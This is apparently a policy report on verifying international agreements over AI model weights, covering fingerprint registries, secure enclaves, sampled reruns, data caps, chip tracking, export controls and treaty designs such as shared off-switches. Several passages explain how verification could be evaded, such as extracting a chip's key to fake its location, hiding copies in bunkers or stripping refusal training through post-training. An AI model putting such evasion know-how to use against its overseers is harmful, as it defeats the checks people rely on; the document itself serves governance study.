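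The record could be a cryptographic fingerprint, a short number that software computes from the whole file. It resembles the checksums engineers use to check a transfer, except that nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same number. Harack and colleagues describe a registry that would list each model's fingerprint alongside its developer, its test results and the computation used to train it.

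The mathematics of fingerprinting is mature, and inspectors can repeat the calculation on their own equipment. A match shows that the file is the registered one, but inspectors have to be sure that the file holds the weights the site really uses. Post-training or rounding gives a model a new fingerprint, so the registry would need an entry for every version.

Secure enclaves could connect the registered file to the work a chip does. An enclave is a protected part of a chip that keeps data encrypted during use, runs only a program the parties have approved, and signs the result with a key stored in the hardware. Inspectors could use one to confirm that a registered model produced certain answers, without seeing its weights. Nvidia, Huawei and other designers have built or announced enclaves, and the UK AI Security Institute has piloted the technology with Anthropic, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues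 report in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

Anyone who relies on an enclave has to trust the company that designed the chip and the factory that made it. China would have to trust an American design, and the United States might have to trust one of Huawei's. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in enclaves and closely related technology in 2024, counting both its own products and a competitor's. Engineers usually can't repair such flaws once a chip has been made, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. In *Verification of Frontier AI*, the UN Scientific Advisory Board judges that enclaves probably would not keep their contents secret from every state.

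Harack and colleagues sketch a check that would depend less on keys inside the chip. Inspectors would send a random problem that a chip could solve within about 50 milliseconds only if the registered model were already in its memory. Loading a model takes at least several seconds, so a chip running something else could not answer in time. If inspectors challenged every declared chip at once, no chip could answer for another. The idea is speculative, and they leave the design of a suitable problem to future work.

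This check proves that the registered model is on a chip, and it also gives limited proof that no other model is there. If the registered model takes up most of the chip's memory, there is little room for a different one. Inspectors can reason this way because they know how much memory the declared chips have. They can't use the same reasoning to rule out copies elsewhere, because nobody knows how much storage exists outside the site.

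Proof of erasure uses the same reasoning. An inspector fills a device's memory with random data and then asks for parts of it back. If the device has no spare room, it can return the data only if it has overwritten what was there before. A correct answer shows that this device no longer holds the model, provided the inspector knows the device's true capacity and has ruled out any connection to other storage. The method would be useful when a party wanted to repurpose chips.

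Memory wiping is at an early stage for AI chips. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft published by MIRI, lists it as one of several supporting defenses and links to a first test.

Most of Cankaya's draft concerns a different check, in which inspectors repeat a sample of a site's work. It is meant for governments that don't trust each other's chips, and would work as follows:

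1. Simple devices on the cables capture everything that enters or leaves a group of servers. They send the inspectors only fingerprints of this traffic, and the owner keeps the data.
2. The inspectors later pick some of the fingerprints at random. The owner must feed the matching data into a sealed environment at the site, where each side has its own computers.
3. Both sides' computers check the data against the fingerprints, run the declared model on the recorded inputs, and compare the new outputs with the old ones.
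4. A result leaves the environment only if the two sides' computers agree.

Under this arrangement, each side trusts its own computers. Both must trust a few optical parts, such as the splitters that duplicate a signal, but these contain no chips and either side can take them apart. Cankaya avoids jointly trusted chips because arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build such electronics for nuclear inspections and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. The goal is a system that costs less than a tenth as much as the hardware it monitors and that engineers could install within months using parts already on sale. The system is still a design, and the draft lists open questions for outside experts.

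Rerunning even a small sample can be powerful. If inspectors repeat a share *s* of all jobs, and *n* of the jobs break the rules, then:

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If inspectors repeat one job in a thousand, their chance of catching at least one violation is about 10 percent when 100 jobs break the rules, and more than 99 percent when 5,000 do. A state that used a forbidden model every day at a declared site would soon be caught. But the sample comes only from declared machines, so it would never include work done by a copy in a bunker, or reveal a copy taken away before the monitoring devices were installed.

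### Limits on outgoing data

A model's weights are very large compared with its answers, so a cap on outgoing data can slow a thief without disturbing customers. DeepSeek's service wrote 168 billion tokens in a day, which is 336 gigabytes at two bytes per token. The model's weights are twice that size at one byte per parameter, so under a daily cap of 336 gigabytes, sending them out would take two days even if the service sent nothing else. Anthropic includes such limits in its security measures, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin note in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (2026).

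An owner can lift its own limits, so they would matter to an exposure agreement only if inspectors controlled them and could also check what people carried out of the building.

Harack and colleagues describe a "digital perimeter", a boundary that data can't cross without the inspectors noticing. In the strictest version, the site has no outside connection and receives encrypted files by hand, with the keys delivered separately. In another, special hardware records all traffic at the boundary. A more unusual version uses two keys, one held by the owner and one by the inspectors, to encrypt everything that leaves, so neither side could read a copied file without the other's consent.

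The two-key version is the most interesting for an exposure agreement because it would make escaped copies useless instead of relying on inspectors to count them. It would be awkward for a commercial service because answers to customers would also leave the site encrypted with the inspectors' key. Harack and colleagues regard any digital perimeter as imperfect without other checks, since inspectors could see data leaving without knowing everything it meant. Inspectors would also need to verify all the hardware inside the perimeter and control everyone's access to it.

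A government would have to let a rival's officials, or some neutral body, supervise what leaves its most valuable data centers. Even then, the perimeter would cover only weights that had never left, such as those of a model still in training.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin's own experiment tested a cap on how much data groups of chips can exchange inside a data center. The cap should prevent large training runs and still permit inference. On two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each, training sent about 1 gigabyte per second between the servers and inference about 10 kilobytes per second, a difference of roughly 100,000 times. Image generation came closest to the proposed cap of 1 megabyte per second, with peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second.

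Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried a training method designed to need less communication. It cut traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the cap still worked. Their prototype used four chips, far fewer than a frontier data center has, and they acknowledge that it lacks realism. The owner's machines report the traffic, so in the simplest version inspectors have to trust the owner. In a stronger version, secure hardware would sign the figures, which again raises the question of who made that hardware.

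In the experiment, loading a model onto the chips exceeded the cap because the weights are much larger than normal inference traffic. At 1 megabyte per second, a 1-terabyte model would take more than 11 days to load, so operators would need permission to exceed the cap temporarily. Inspectors could use those requests to log when each group of declared chips received a new model. The cap is otherwise designed not to restrict inference, so it could help enforce an agreement that restricts only training, but it would not limit the use of a finished model.

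### Why the main studies count chips

The largest studies of AI verification mostly try to account for chips, because chips are much easier to find than files. Baker and colleagues considered electricity and stored data as other things inspectors might count, but electricity has too many other uses and stored data takes up too little space. The UN Scientific Advisory Board likewise contrasts computing hardware, which is physical, with data and algorithms, which people can easily copy and share.

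Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' task into four parts. Inspectors must establish that declared work happened as the owner described it, that it followed the rules, and that the declared chips did no other large-scale work, for example by checking whether the power they used matches the jobs on record. They must also rule out large undeclared groups of chips. Only this last part concerns a copy in a bunker, and it has the least to do with fingerprints and enclaves.

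*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) advises inspectors to follow chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret data centers. Such data centers may be hard to detect, and many small ones can increasingly work together as one, but the supply chain for advanced chips passes through very few companies. Inspectors could begin with existing methods, such as visiting sites, counting chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Baker and colleagues would likewise check the locations of randomly chosen chips, from manufacture to destruction. They consider satellite images and searches of suspicious sites useful supplements, but ones that an owner could evade.

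Chips already in circulation are harder to trace. Harack and colleagues point out that the more of a known supply inspectors can account for, the less can be in secret use. This limits how much computing power can be hidden, but the limit may be high. If inspectors accounted for 99 percent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025, 200,000 would still be unaccounted for, enough for 2,000 sites with 100 each.

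Small sites are also outside the scope Baker and colleagues set. They define large-scale use as thousands of high-end chips working for several months, partly to keep inspectors out of smaller businesses and people's own computers. Their methods might therefore find the 5,000 hidden chips in the earlier example of a strike, but Baker and colleagues don't claim the same for a site with 100. They acknowledge that a frontier model may not have to run on a large scale to be dangerous. They think enclaves and cable monitoring might eventually extend to small-scale use, if every copy of a model stays encrypted except on monitored chips.

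For many purposes, counting chips is more useful than counting copies. Ten copies of a model can do no more work than one if there are only enough chips to run one. A reliable chip count would put an upper bound on the size of a hidden research staff or military service, however many copies the state had saved. It would help much less against a state using the model to search for software flaws.

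Some rules would require inspectors to follow every copy of a model. Scher and Thiergart call this difficult because inspectors would have to know about all inference everywhere. They think the most promising approach is to stop weights from leaving a data center and monitor it closely. MIRI's *Summary* of their work, published in March 2026, suggests that this may be feasible if developers can secure the weights in a small number of data centers. Existing models don't meet that condition because companies have spread them widely and the laboratories' security is still weak.

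Even the checks on chips need more work. Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not yet verify rules on the computing done in data centers, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart expect most of the methods they reviewed to need years of research, though they think physical access to sites can often make up for missing technology. Experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagreed widely about checks built into hardware. The most optimistic thought these could be produced at scale with two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic thought it was impossible.

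An exposure agreement would remove one common obstacle to declaring where chips are. Harack and colleagues expect armed forces to resist telling a rival, because the rival could use the information to plan an attack. Parties to an exposure agreement would already have accepted that risk at their declared sites. As a precedent, Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But a party that wanted a protected reserve would have a strong reason not to declare it.

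### Evidence after the fact

If a hidden copy is found, inspectors may be able to tell where it came from. A developer can watermark a model's weights by adding a faint pattern that identifies them without noticeably changing how the model works. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found this a cheap and effective way to trace stolen weights. It would help less against an owner who hides a copy of its own model, because the owner has no reason to mark that copy. Inspectors could insist on adding their own watermark to every declared model, but they would need access to the weights, and they would still have to find the copy first.

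Inspectors are more likely to get a first clue from people. Baker and colleagues favor formal programs that would let employees meet inspectors regularly, report violations anonymously and be paid for reporting them. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies in their accounts. States could start using these methods quickly because they need little new technology. Their success would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal those people were.

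Training a frontier model involves many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably leave out many people who built and maintained the data centers. Copying the finished weights might take only a few trusted employees. A hidden site that ran the copy would need more people, including builders, guards and engineers, so whistleblowers are more likely to expose a working site than a stored file. Automation may reduce the number of people needed over time.

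The delivery to Los Alamos shows how little attention a transfer can attract. Vox described it 11 months later, and nobody seems to have tried hard to conceal it. A government that wanted to keep a transfer secret would presumably hide it better.

Intelligence agencies can look for hidden copies without the other side's cooperation, for example by recruiting someone at the site, intercepting messages about it or breaking into its computers. According to Baker and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies. But this evidence can be hard to use. Harack and colleagues note that a state may keep quiet about a violation because revealing it could expose a source, and other parties may not believe a claim they can't check.

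Intelligence can also be wrong. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence. The risk is greater with weights, because a state falsely accused of hiding a copy has no way to clear itself. It can open the suspected building, but the accuser can always say that the file is somewhere else. Under an agreement that relies on the threat of sabotage, a state might use such an accusation to justify an attack. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to unclear evidence in stages, starting with a request for clarification and then moving to a focused investigation or a temporary halt at the site. That would work better for a suspected data center, where inspectors can look for chips, than for a suspected file.

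Harack and colleagues recommend combining checks that work independently. If a violator has a 20 percent chance of evading one check and a 5 percent chance of evading another, the chance of evading both is 1 percent. That holds only if the checks fail for unrelated reasons. A small site with a few servers and a handful of loyal staff could escape several checks at once, because it uses little power, needs few chips and gives few people anything to report. A stored copy that nobody runs would leave even less to detect.

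## What do today's laws on moving weights show?

Governments have defined weights well enough to regulate the companies that hold them. But these rules are export controls, which require a company to get a license before it sends sensitive goods or technology to foreigners. They don't stop a state from copying its own model. The United States created an export control for weights in January 2025 and dropped it four months later, then restricted two models for less than three weeks in June 2026. China proposed its own controls in October 2026.

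### The American rule of January 2025

On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS, the Commerce Department's export bureau, created a legal category for weights, numbered 4E091. It covered certain advanced closed-weight models with both civilian and military uses, but no open-weight models. A company would have needed a license to send such a model's weights to any country if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. BIS planned to presume refusal for every application (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, 2025). The category also covered some weights made abroad, because many foreign developers train on chips that depend on American technology.

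Companies never had to comply with the rule. The deadline was May 15, 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). On May 13, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The department objected to the burden on companies and to the wider framework around 4E091, which ranked friendly countries in tiers for chip exports. The repeal is therefore poor evidence on whether a control on weights could have worked.

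The rule is more useful as an attempt at a definition. An honest developer can easily count training operations because it knows how many chips it used and for how long. But the count describes how a model was trained, and an outsider can't determine it from the file. Like the limits in MIRI's draft treaty, a fixed threshold also becomes less effective as training methods improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, a model that needed 10^26 operations in January 2025 would need only about an eighth as many by December 2026, and its developer could then export it without a license.

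### The order of June 12, 2026

The next American control named specific models instead of defining weights. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which the department can use to tell a single company that it needs a license for a particular item. The letter covered Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's newest models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a license before it exported or transferred either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world.

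Fortune (2026) reported that "foreign person" included people inside the United States, even Anthropic's own noncitizen employees. This follows an old principle of American export law that showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California can count as an export. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for all customers, including Americans (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The Commerce Department ended the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert, and Anthropic restored the models on July 1.

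Mayer Brown reads the order as covering both the models themselves, including their weights, and the service of letting people use them. In practice, the order cut off access. Customers of a closed model never receive the weights, but send questions to the developer's computers and get answers back. Anthropic presumably kept the weights on the same servers throughout, and there is no sign that anyone asked it to delete or surrender a copy.

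Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented extension of technology-transfer rules to the mere use of a model, and says it raised legal questions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government did not publish the order when it issued it, so early legal analysis had to start from Anthropic's description. No court seems to have ruled on this use of the rules before the department withdrew the order.

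Anthropic shut the service down on the evening of the order, which shows how quickly a government can restrict a model when one company runs every important copy and complies. The episode is weaker evidence that the US government could take a copy for itself, because forbidding a company to serve foreigners is a different power from making it hand over its weights.

### China's draft of October 16, 2026

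China's draft comes closer to a general control on weights. On October 16, China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), and its science ministry published Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The ministries asked for comments by November 15. On November 2, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December.

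The announcement leaves the technical tests to an annex. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a Chinese magazine article, lists three for large models, and a model that meets any one of them would need an export license:

- training took at least 10^26 operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

*谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from 玉渊谭天, an account run by the state broadcaster, gives the same three figures. *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), a report by the business news outlet Caixin (财新), confirms the parameter figure.

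A parameter count is easier to check than a count of operations, since anyone who holds the file can do it, but it is also easy to stay under. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, too few to meet that test, yet 荣 puts it in the world's top ten. The ranking test would catch such a model, but only once outsiders have been able to compare it with others, which they can't do if its owner keeps it secret. A model could also drop out of the controls without any change to its weights, because its ranking falls when competitors release something better. The ministry partly intends this. In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a transcript of its answers to reporters, the ministry promises to take outdated technology off the list as the field advances.

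The draft's separate tests for agents measure what the software does. According to 荣, one test measures whether an agent can split a task into at least 20 steps with a given accuracy, and another whether it can choose correctly among 200 or more outside tools at least 90 percent of the time. A regulator has to run the agent to apply these tests, so they work only with the owner's cooperation.

Some exports would be banned outright, including models trained on what Chinese law calls core data, and high-performance agents built mainly for defense, critical infrastructure or central government work. These are the systems a rival would most like to know about, and the ban would keep them in China.

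Until the final catalogue takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. The announcement from China's Ministry of Commerce applies this requirement to selling the technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, and letting a foreign owner take control of the company that has it. The requirement also covers deals that were under way on October 16. The company must report who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what price.

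The rule on foreign owners followed Beijing's decision in April 2026 to block Meta's purchase of Manus, a start-up that built a popular AI agent in China. Manus had moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for more than $2 billion. 荣 considers the affair a major reason for the new controls, which suggests that the government was mainly worried about companies taking Chinese technology out of the country.

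The ministry treats remote use very differently from how the June order does. 谢 and 黄 (2026) report for the state news agency Xinhua, in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, that the ministry looks at whether restricted technology moves out of China. Installing a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad would count as an export, but letting foreigners use the same model through an app, a website or a programming interface would not.

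Under China's draft rules, a Chinese company that puts a restricted model on its own cloud servers abroad would still need a license, but could get it almost automatically because the ministry considers the risk fairly easy to control. The same would apply to technology exported to a data center that a Chinese company builds and runs in another country. These copies would be a particular problem for an exposure agreement, because a copy under the owner's control in a foreign data center is one of the most likely to survive a strike at home. The draft would also make it one of the easiest to create lawfully.

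### Models that everyone already has

The Chinese draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers, according to the ministry's announcement. The exemption covers the open versions of Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, which both have more than 2 trillion parameters. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is about as large but closed, so Rong expects the controls to apply to it. Developers would need a license to publish a new model, but Caixin reports that they would get it automatically.

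玉渊谭天 reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax have already completed the interim registration and have since published models and licensed technology abroad. 玉渊谭天 has a reason to present the rules as harmless, but if the report is right, some of the first exports to pass through China's new system resulted in weights that anyone in the world could download.

Once a model's weights are published, every party to an exposure agreement has a copy, so a rule against moving them no longer prevents anything. Khawam argues that developers lose control of weights when they publish them, and that export controls can still work only at the right chokepoints. Much of the 2026 debate was about which chokepoints remain.

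A government could act before publication by requiring a license for open release and refusing to grant it. An essay in Just Security objects that developers would have to check who their users were, which would end open access while doing little about domestic misuse. In the United States, such a rule might also conflict with the constitutional protection of speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but wants any licensing system to include free-speech safeguards in case they are. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a government could carry out a ban on open weights.

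According to an essay in Lawfare, one idea in Washington was to make companies liable for hosting Chinese open models for others, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations signed a letter against broad restrictions. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) proposes dropping export controls that don't achieve their aims and relying more on the firms that provide access to models. It also supports keeping open models available so that defensive tools can spread.

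Chips are the chokepoint with the best chance of affecting another government, though even here expectations are modest. A separate 2026 essay in Just Security argues that controls on chipmaking equipment still cause serious delays, but questions whether export controls can decide who leads in AI once open weights have spread. The US rule of November 2026 also works by controlling chips, in this case those in overseas data centers, and it affects large users far more than small ones.

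Pressure on hosting companies can keep a model away from ordinary customers, but it doesn't stop a state from downloading Kimi K3 and running it on its own chips in a bunker. That copy should alarm rivals less than most copies would, because they can download and test the same file without stealing anything. They can't see any post-training the state has added in private, or how many chips it has for running the result.

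### Whom the laws bind

A closed model is a better test of what export law can do, because its owner still controls who has it. The table applies the two American measures and the Chinese draft to four ways a closed model might reach new users or places, assuming the model is advanced enough for each measure to apply.

| Action | US rule of January 2025 | US order of June 2026 | China's draft, once in force |
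|---|---|---|---|
| A developer sends the weights to a foreign customer | License needed, normally refused | License needed | License needed |
| A foreign customer uses the model over the internet | Not covered | License needed | Not covered |
| A developer copies the weights to its own data center abroad | License needed, with some exceptions | License needed | License needed, but almost automatic |
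| A government copies the weights to a bunker at home | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The case in the bottom row matters most for an exposure agreement, and no version of export law is likely to cover it, because the weights don't cross a border or pass to a foreigner. For example, OpenAI's briefcases of model weights went to Los Alamos, a US government laboratory, without leaving the country. Rule 4E091 would not have blocked that transfer even if it had been in force.

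A government would have little more trouble keeping a copy abroad. Chinese law defines a technology export as a transfer out of mainland China through trade, investment, or economic and technical cooperation, according to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*. An army that carries a model to its own overseas base is probably doing none of these. American export rules have long let government agencies send most controlled items to their own staff abroad without a license. Where a government does need a license to move a copy, it grants that license itself.

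Export controls and an exposure agreement also serve opposite interests. A state restricts exports to protect itself, by keeping its best technology out of foreign hands. By that reasoning, and to prevent theft, the safest place for the weights is a well-guarded building at home. Under an exposure agreement, the other states worry about the copy in that building.

The ABM Treaty was a different kind of law because it bound the two governments themselves. Neither could excuse itself by issuing a permit, and in the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, the United States could hold the Soviet Union to a legal commitment. No comparable commitment exists for weights. A company that exports them illegally can face fines or prosecution at home, but a state that hides its own copy breaks no rule that another state could invoke.

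## Should such an agreement cover weights at all?

No current law stops a state from hiding a copy of its own model, so the parties to an exposure agreement would have to write a ban themselves or do without one. They have at least five options. Most come from proposals to pause or limit AI, which were not designed to keep sites open to attack, so they need some adapting.

### Leave weights out

The least restrictive agreement would limit training without restricting finished models. Each party would declare its large training sites, leave them unfortified and keep its training runs within the agreed limit. It could copy existing weights anywhere. Hendrycks and Khoja propose something close to this when they ask states not to harden AI development. Scher and colleagues do too, in a draft treaty that caps new training but lets people keep running existing models.

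This would place little burden on the parties. Companies could serve customers from any data center, and inspectors would never need access to the weights. The main practical problem is that a protected site could switch from running models to training one. Scher and Thiergart recommend early work on chips that can only do inference. If protected buildings could hold only such chips, the 55,000 protected chips in the earlier example could keep an AI service going after a strike but could not train a successor. The chips would have to be designed so that even a determined government could not train on them, which is much harder than making a chip suited to inference.

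Leaving weights out also weakens the usual safeguard of a notice period for withdrawal. Finke recommends four months. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about that long, and the parties would need time to stay ahead of an outsider who had started to build one. But a state that already has a copy of the weights and the chips to run them doesn't need to build a data center. If an existing model is dangerous enough, that state could do everything its rivals fear without withdrawing from the agreement or violating it.

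### Limit the chips that could run a copy

The parties could instead cap the number of AI chips each keeps outside declared sites. Each would declare its chips and, as Scher and Thiergart advise, account for new ones from the factory onward. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide chip registry, a record of each chip's successive owners, and identity checks on buyers. The proposal is meant to provide a "pause button" for large training runs, but the same measures would also limit how many chips a state could have for running a copy of the weights.

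Chips could also report where they are. In the method Scher and Thiergart describe, a chip answers messages from servers around the world and signs each answer with a secret key stored in its hardware. The time each answer takes limits how far away the chip can be:

greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometers away. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but can't make it seem nearer. But an owner who extracted the chip's key could put that key in another machine at the declared site and move the chip to a bunker. Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better protection against tampering before anyone relied on this method.

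The size of the cap on undeclared chips would depend on what the parties fear. At the middle estimate of two agents per chip, keeping a hidden research staff below 2,000 agents would require a cap of 1,000 chips, or 0.005 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025. A cap of 50,000 chips, or 0.25 percent, would rule out a staff of 100,000 agents and is much more realistic. Neither cap would stop a site with 100 chips from searching for software flaws.

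The burden would fall partly on companies that have nothing to do with frontier AI. They would have to report their chips and who rents them, and an inspector might ask to visit. Governments would also give their rivals a fairly complete list of targets, though they would already have accepted most of that under the broad form of an exposure agreement.

### Register models and restrict where they are kept

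Under a third design, each party would register its most capable models and keep their weights only at named sites. Harack and colleagues describe the registry. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting weights to named sites as a way to monitor everything a model does.

An exposure agreement would have to name only exposed sites. A strike could then destroy both the model and the means of training its successor, which would restore the threat that copies undermine. For the same reason, a state would find this rule very hard to obey. Backups at a second exposed site would protect it against fires and faults, but one thorough attack would permanently destroy its best model, so it would be tempted to keep an illegal backup as well.

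The rule is more likely to work for future models. The parties could register each model before training began and keep every checkpoint inside a monitored site. They would have to exempt existing models, which are already too widespread, but those would soon fall behind newer ones unless the agreement also stopped training.

If the agreement covered weights, companies would have to serve the world from a few places, which would slow answers for distant users and leave fewer backup sites. Customers who need a model on their own isolated machines would lose it. The copy of o3 at Los Alamos would have been illegal unless the United States declared the laboratory's computer and left it open to attack, which a nuclear weapons laboratory would be very unlikely to accept.

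### Tie weights to chips, or share an off-switch

Model locking could make a hidden copy useless. The owner would encrypt the weights so that only approved chips had the key to read them, and a state that carried the file to a bunker couldn't run it on the chips there. Al Ramiah and colleagues include model locking among their technical measures, along with licenses that a chip needs to keep working.

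An off-switch would act on the chips themselves. Finke mentions proposals in which the parties collectively hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt AI development by withholding its own. Such a system could work like this:

1. Engineers attach a secure processor to every declared AI chip, and the chip runs only while the processor has a valid license.
2. A license lasts 30 days and needs a signature from every party.
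3. The parties renew the licenses as long as they are satisfied with one another's conduct.
4. If one of them refuses, the chips stop within 30 days.

The halt would serve the same purpose as sabotage does under MAIM without destroying anything, and a state that acted on a false alarm could reverse it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test one kind of secure processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. The processor would save snapshots of a chip's memory and control which other chips that chip could exchange data with. An enclosure might destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it.

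The drawback is that every party gains power over the others' economies, because a refusal would also stop civilian services on the same chips. Finke considers an agreement among the NATO countries and China, which would have 33 keys. If each party had a 1 percent chance per year of withholding its key over an unrelated dispute, the chance of at least one shutdown in a year would be about 28 percent. Requiring several refusals for a shutdown would reduce that risk, but then China could not stop an American project alone, as it would want to.

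Locks and off-switches share a gap, because a developer could save a copy of the weights before anyone locks them and run it on older chips without a secure processor. A state that worried about a shutdown would have an extra reason to hide some of those chips, since they would be the only ones its rivals couldn't turn off. Both devices would therefore work best combined with a reliable count of chips.

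Scher and Thiergart also suggest that developers train models to refuse any task that violates an international agreement. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult for later ones. Anyone with a copy of the weights could remove this safeguard through ordinary post-training.

### Stop before a model is dangerous in use

Under the last design, the parties would stop training while even the best finished model was safe in anyone's hands, so copies would not be dangerous. This situation suits MIRI's draft treaty best. The parties would also lose more under this design than under any other if the models they gave up would have been safe and useful. The agreement also has to cover nearly everyone. Scher argues that a treaty to prevent superintelligence must be global because superintelligence would threaten people everywhere,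 wherever somebody built it.

The hard part is deciding which models to forbid. A September 2026 essay proposes a limit based on breakout time, modeled on the Iran deal. It would forbid any model from which a skilled, well-funded team could reach dangerous capabilities in less than two or three years. The dangerous capabilities are self-improvement without human help and the ability to help people carry out attacks with biological weapons. The author wants one year of warning but sets a longer limit because AI progress is hard to forecast.

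Each kilogram of uranium takes about as much work to enrich as the last, but AI development speeds up because each model helps to build the next. The final fifth of the way to a dangerous model may therefore take less time than the fifth before it, so the limit must be set well below the dangerous level. The parties could lengthen the breakout time by permitting only weaker models or fewer chips. In the essay's example, permitting OpenAI's GPT-6 with a certain number of chips might give the same breakout time as permitting Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0 with twice as many. If a more efficient training method leaked, the body in charge could lower the limit.

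The author thinks developers are one or two years away from AI that improves itself. A breakout time of two or three years would therefore require reversing some AI progress, and the author favors destroying the weights of GPT-6 and of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1.

Inspectors could not confirm that every copy had been deleted. Suppose breakout would take three years starting from the best permitted model, but one year from a model that the agreement required states to delete. A state that secretly kept a copy of that model would be one year from breakout while its rivals planned for three. The essay's safety margin might cover the difference, but it would then leave no room for the forecasting errors it was meant to cover. The parties would be safer if they assumed that every model ever trained still exists, and set chip limits that would give enough warning of a breakout starting from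 the best of them.

### OpenAI's proposed limits and Anthropic's reply

*People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026 by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, chief executive and president of the American developer OpenAI, argues for a related idea, which is to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that laboratories would agree on a series of thresholds and would have to show enough safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

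They suggested perplexity as a shared measure, following Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining. The model reads a passage it has not seen and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next token. The calculation uses only the probability *p* that it gave to the token that really came next:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(p)

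A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of about 0.69. Its perplexity would be 2, as though it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower scores mean better predictions, so a limit would forbid developers from training a model that scored below a certain value.

A fixed limit could go out of date fast. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) used scores OpenAI published for 13 models on some of its own code. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. If the parties set a limit 0.05 below the best current score, developers would reach it in about four months at the new pace, compared with more than two years at the old one.

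Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work on shared measures, but found three drawbacks in using this measure as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, describes the drawbacks.

The measure misses what a model learns after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same pretraining score, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 did better than o3 on pretraining but worse on capability (137 against 149), so a limit could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the stronger model. Developers could also change their training in ways that worsened the score without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining would also push them toward reinforcement learning,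 the trial-and-error stage that follows. Kaplan thinks this stage carries a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

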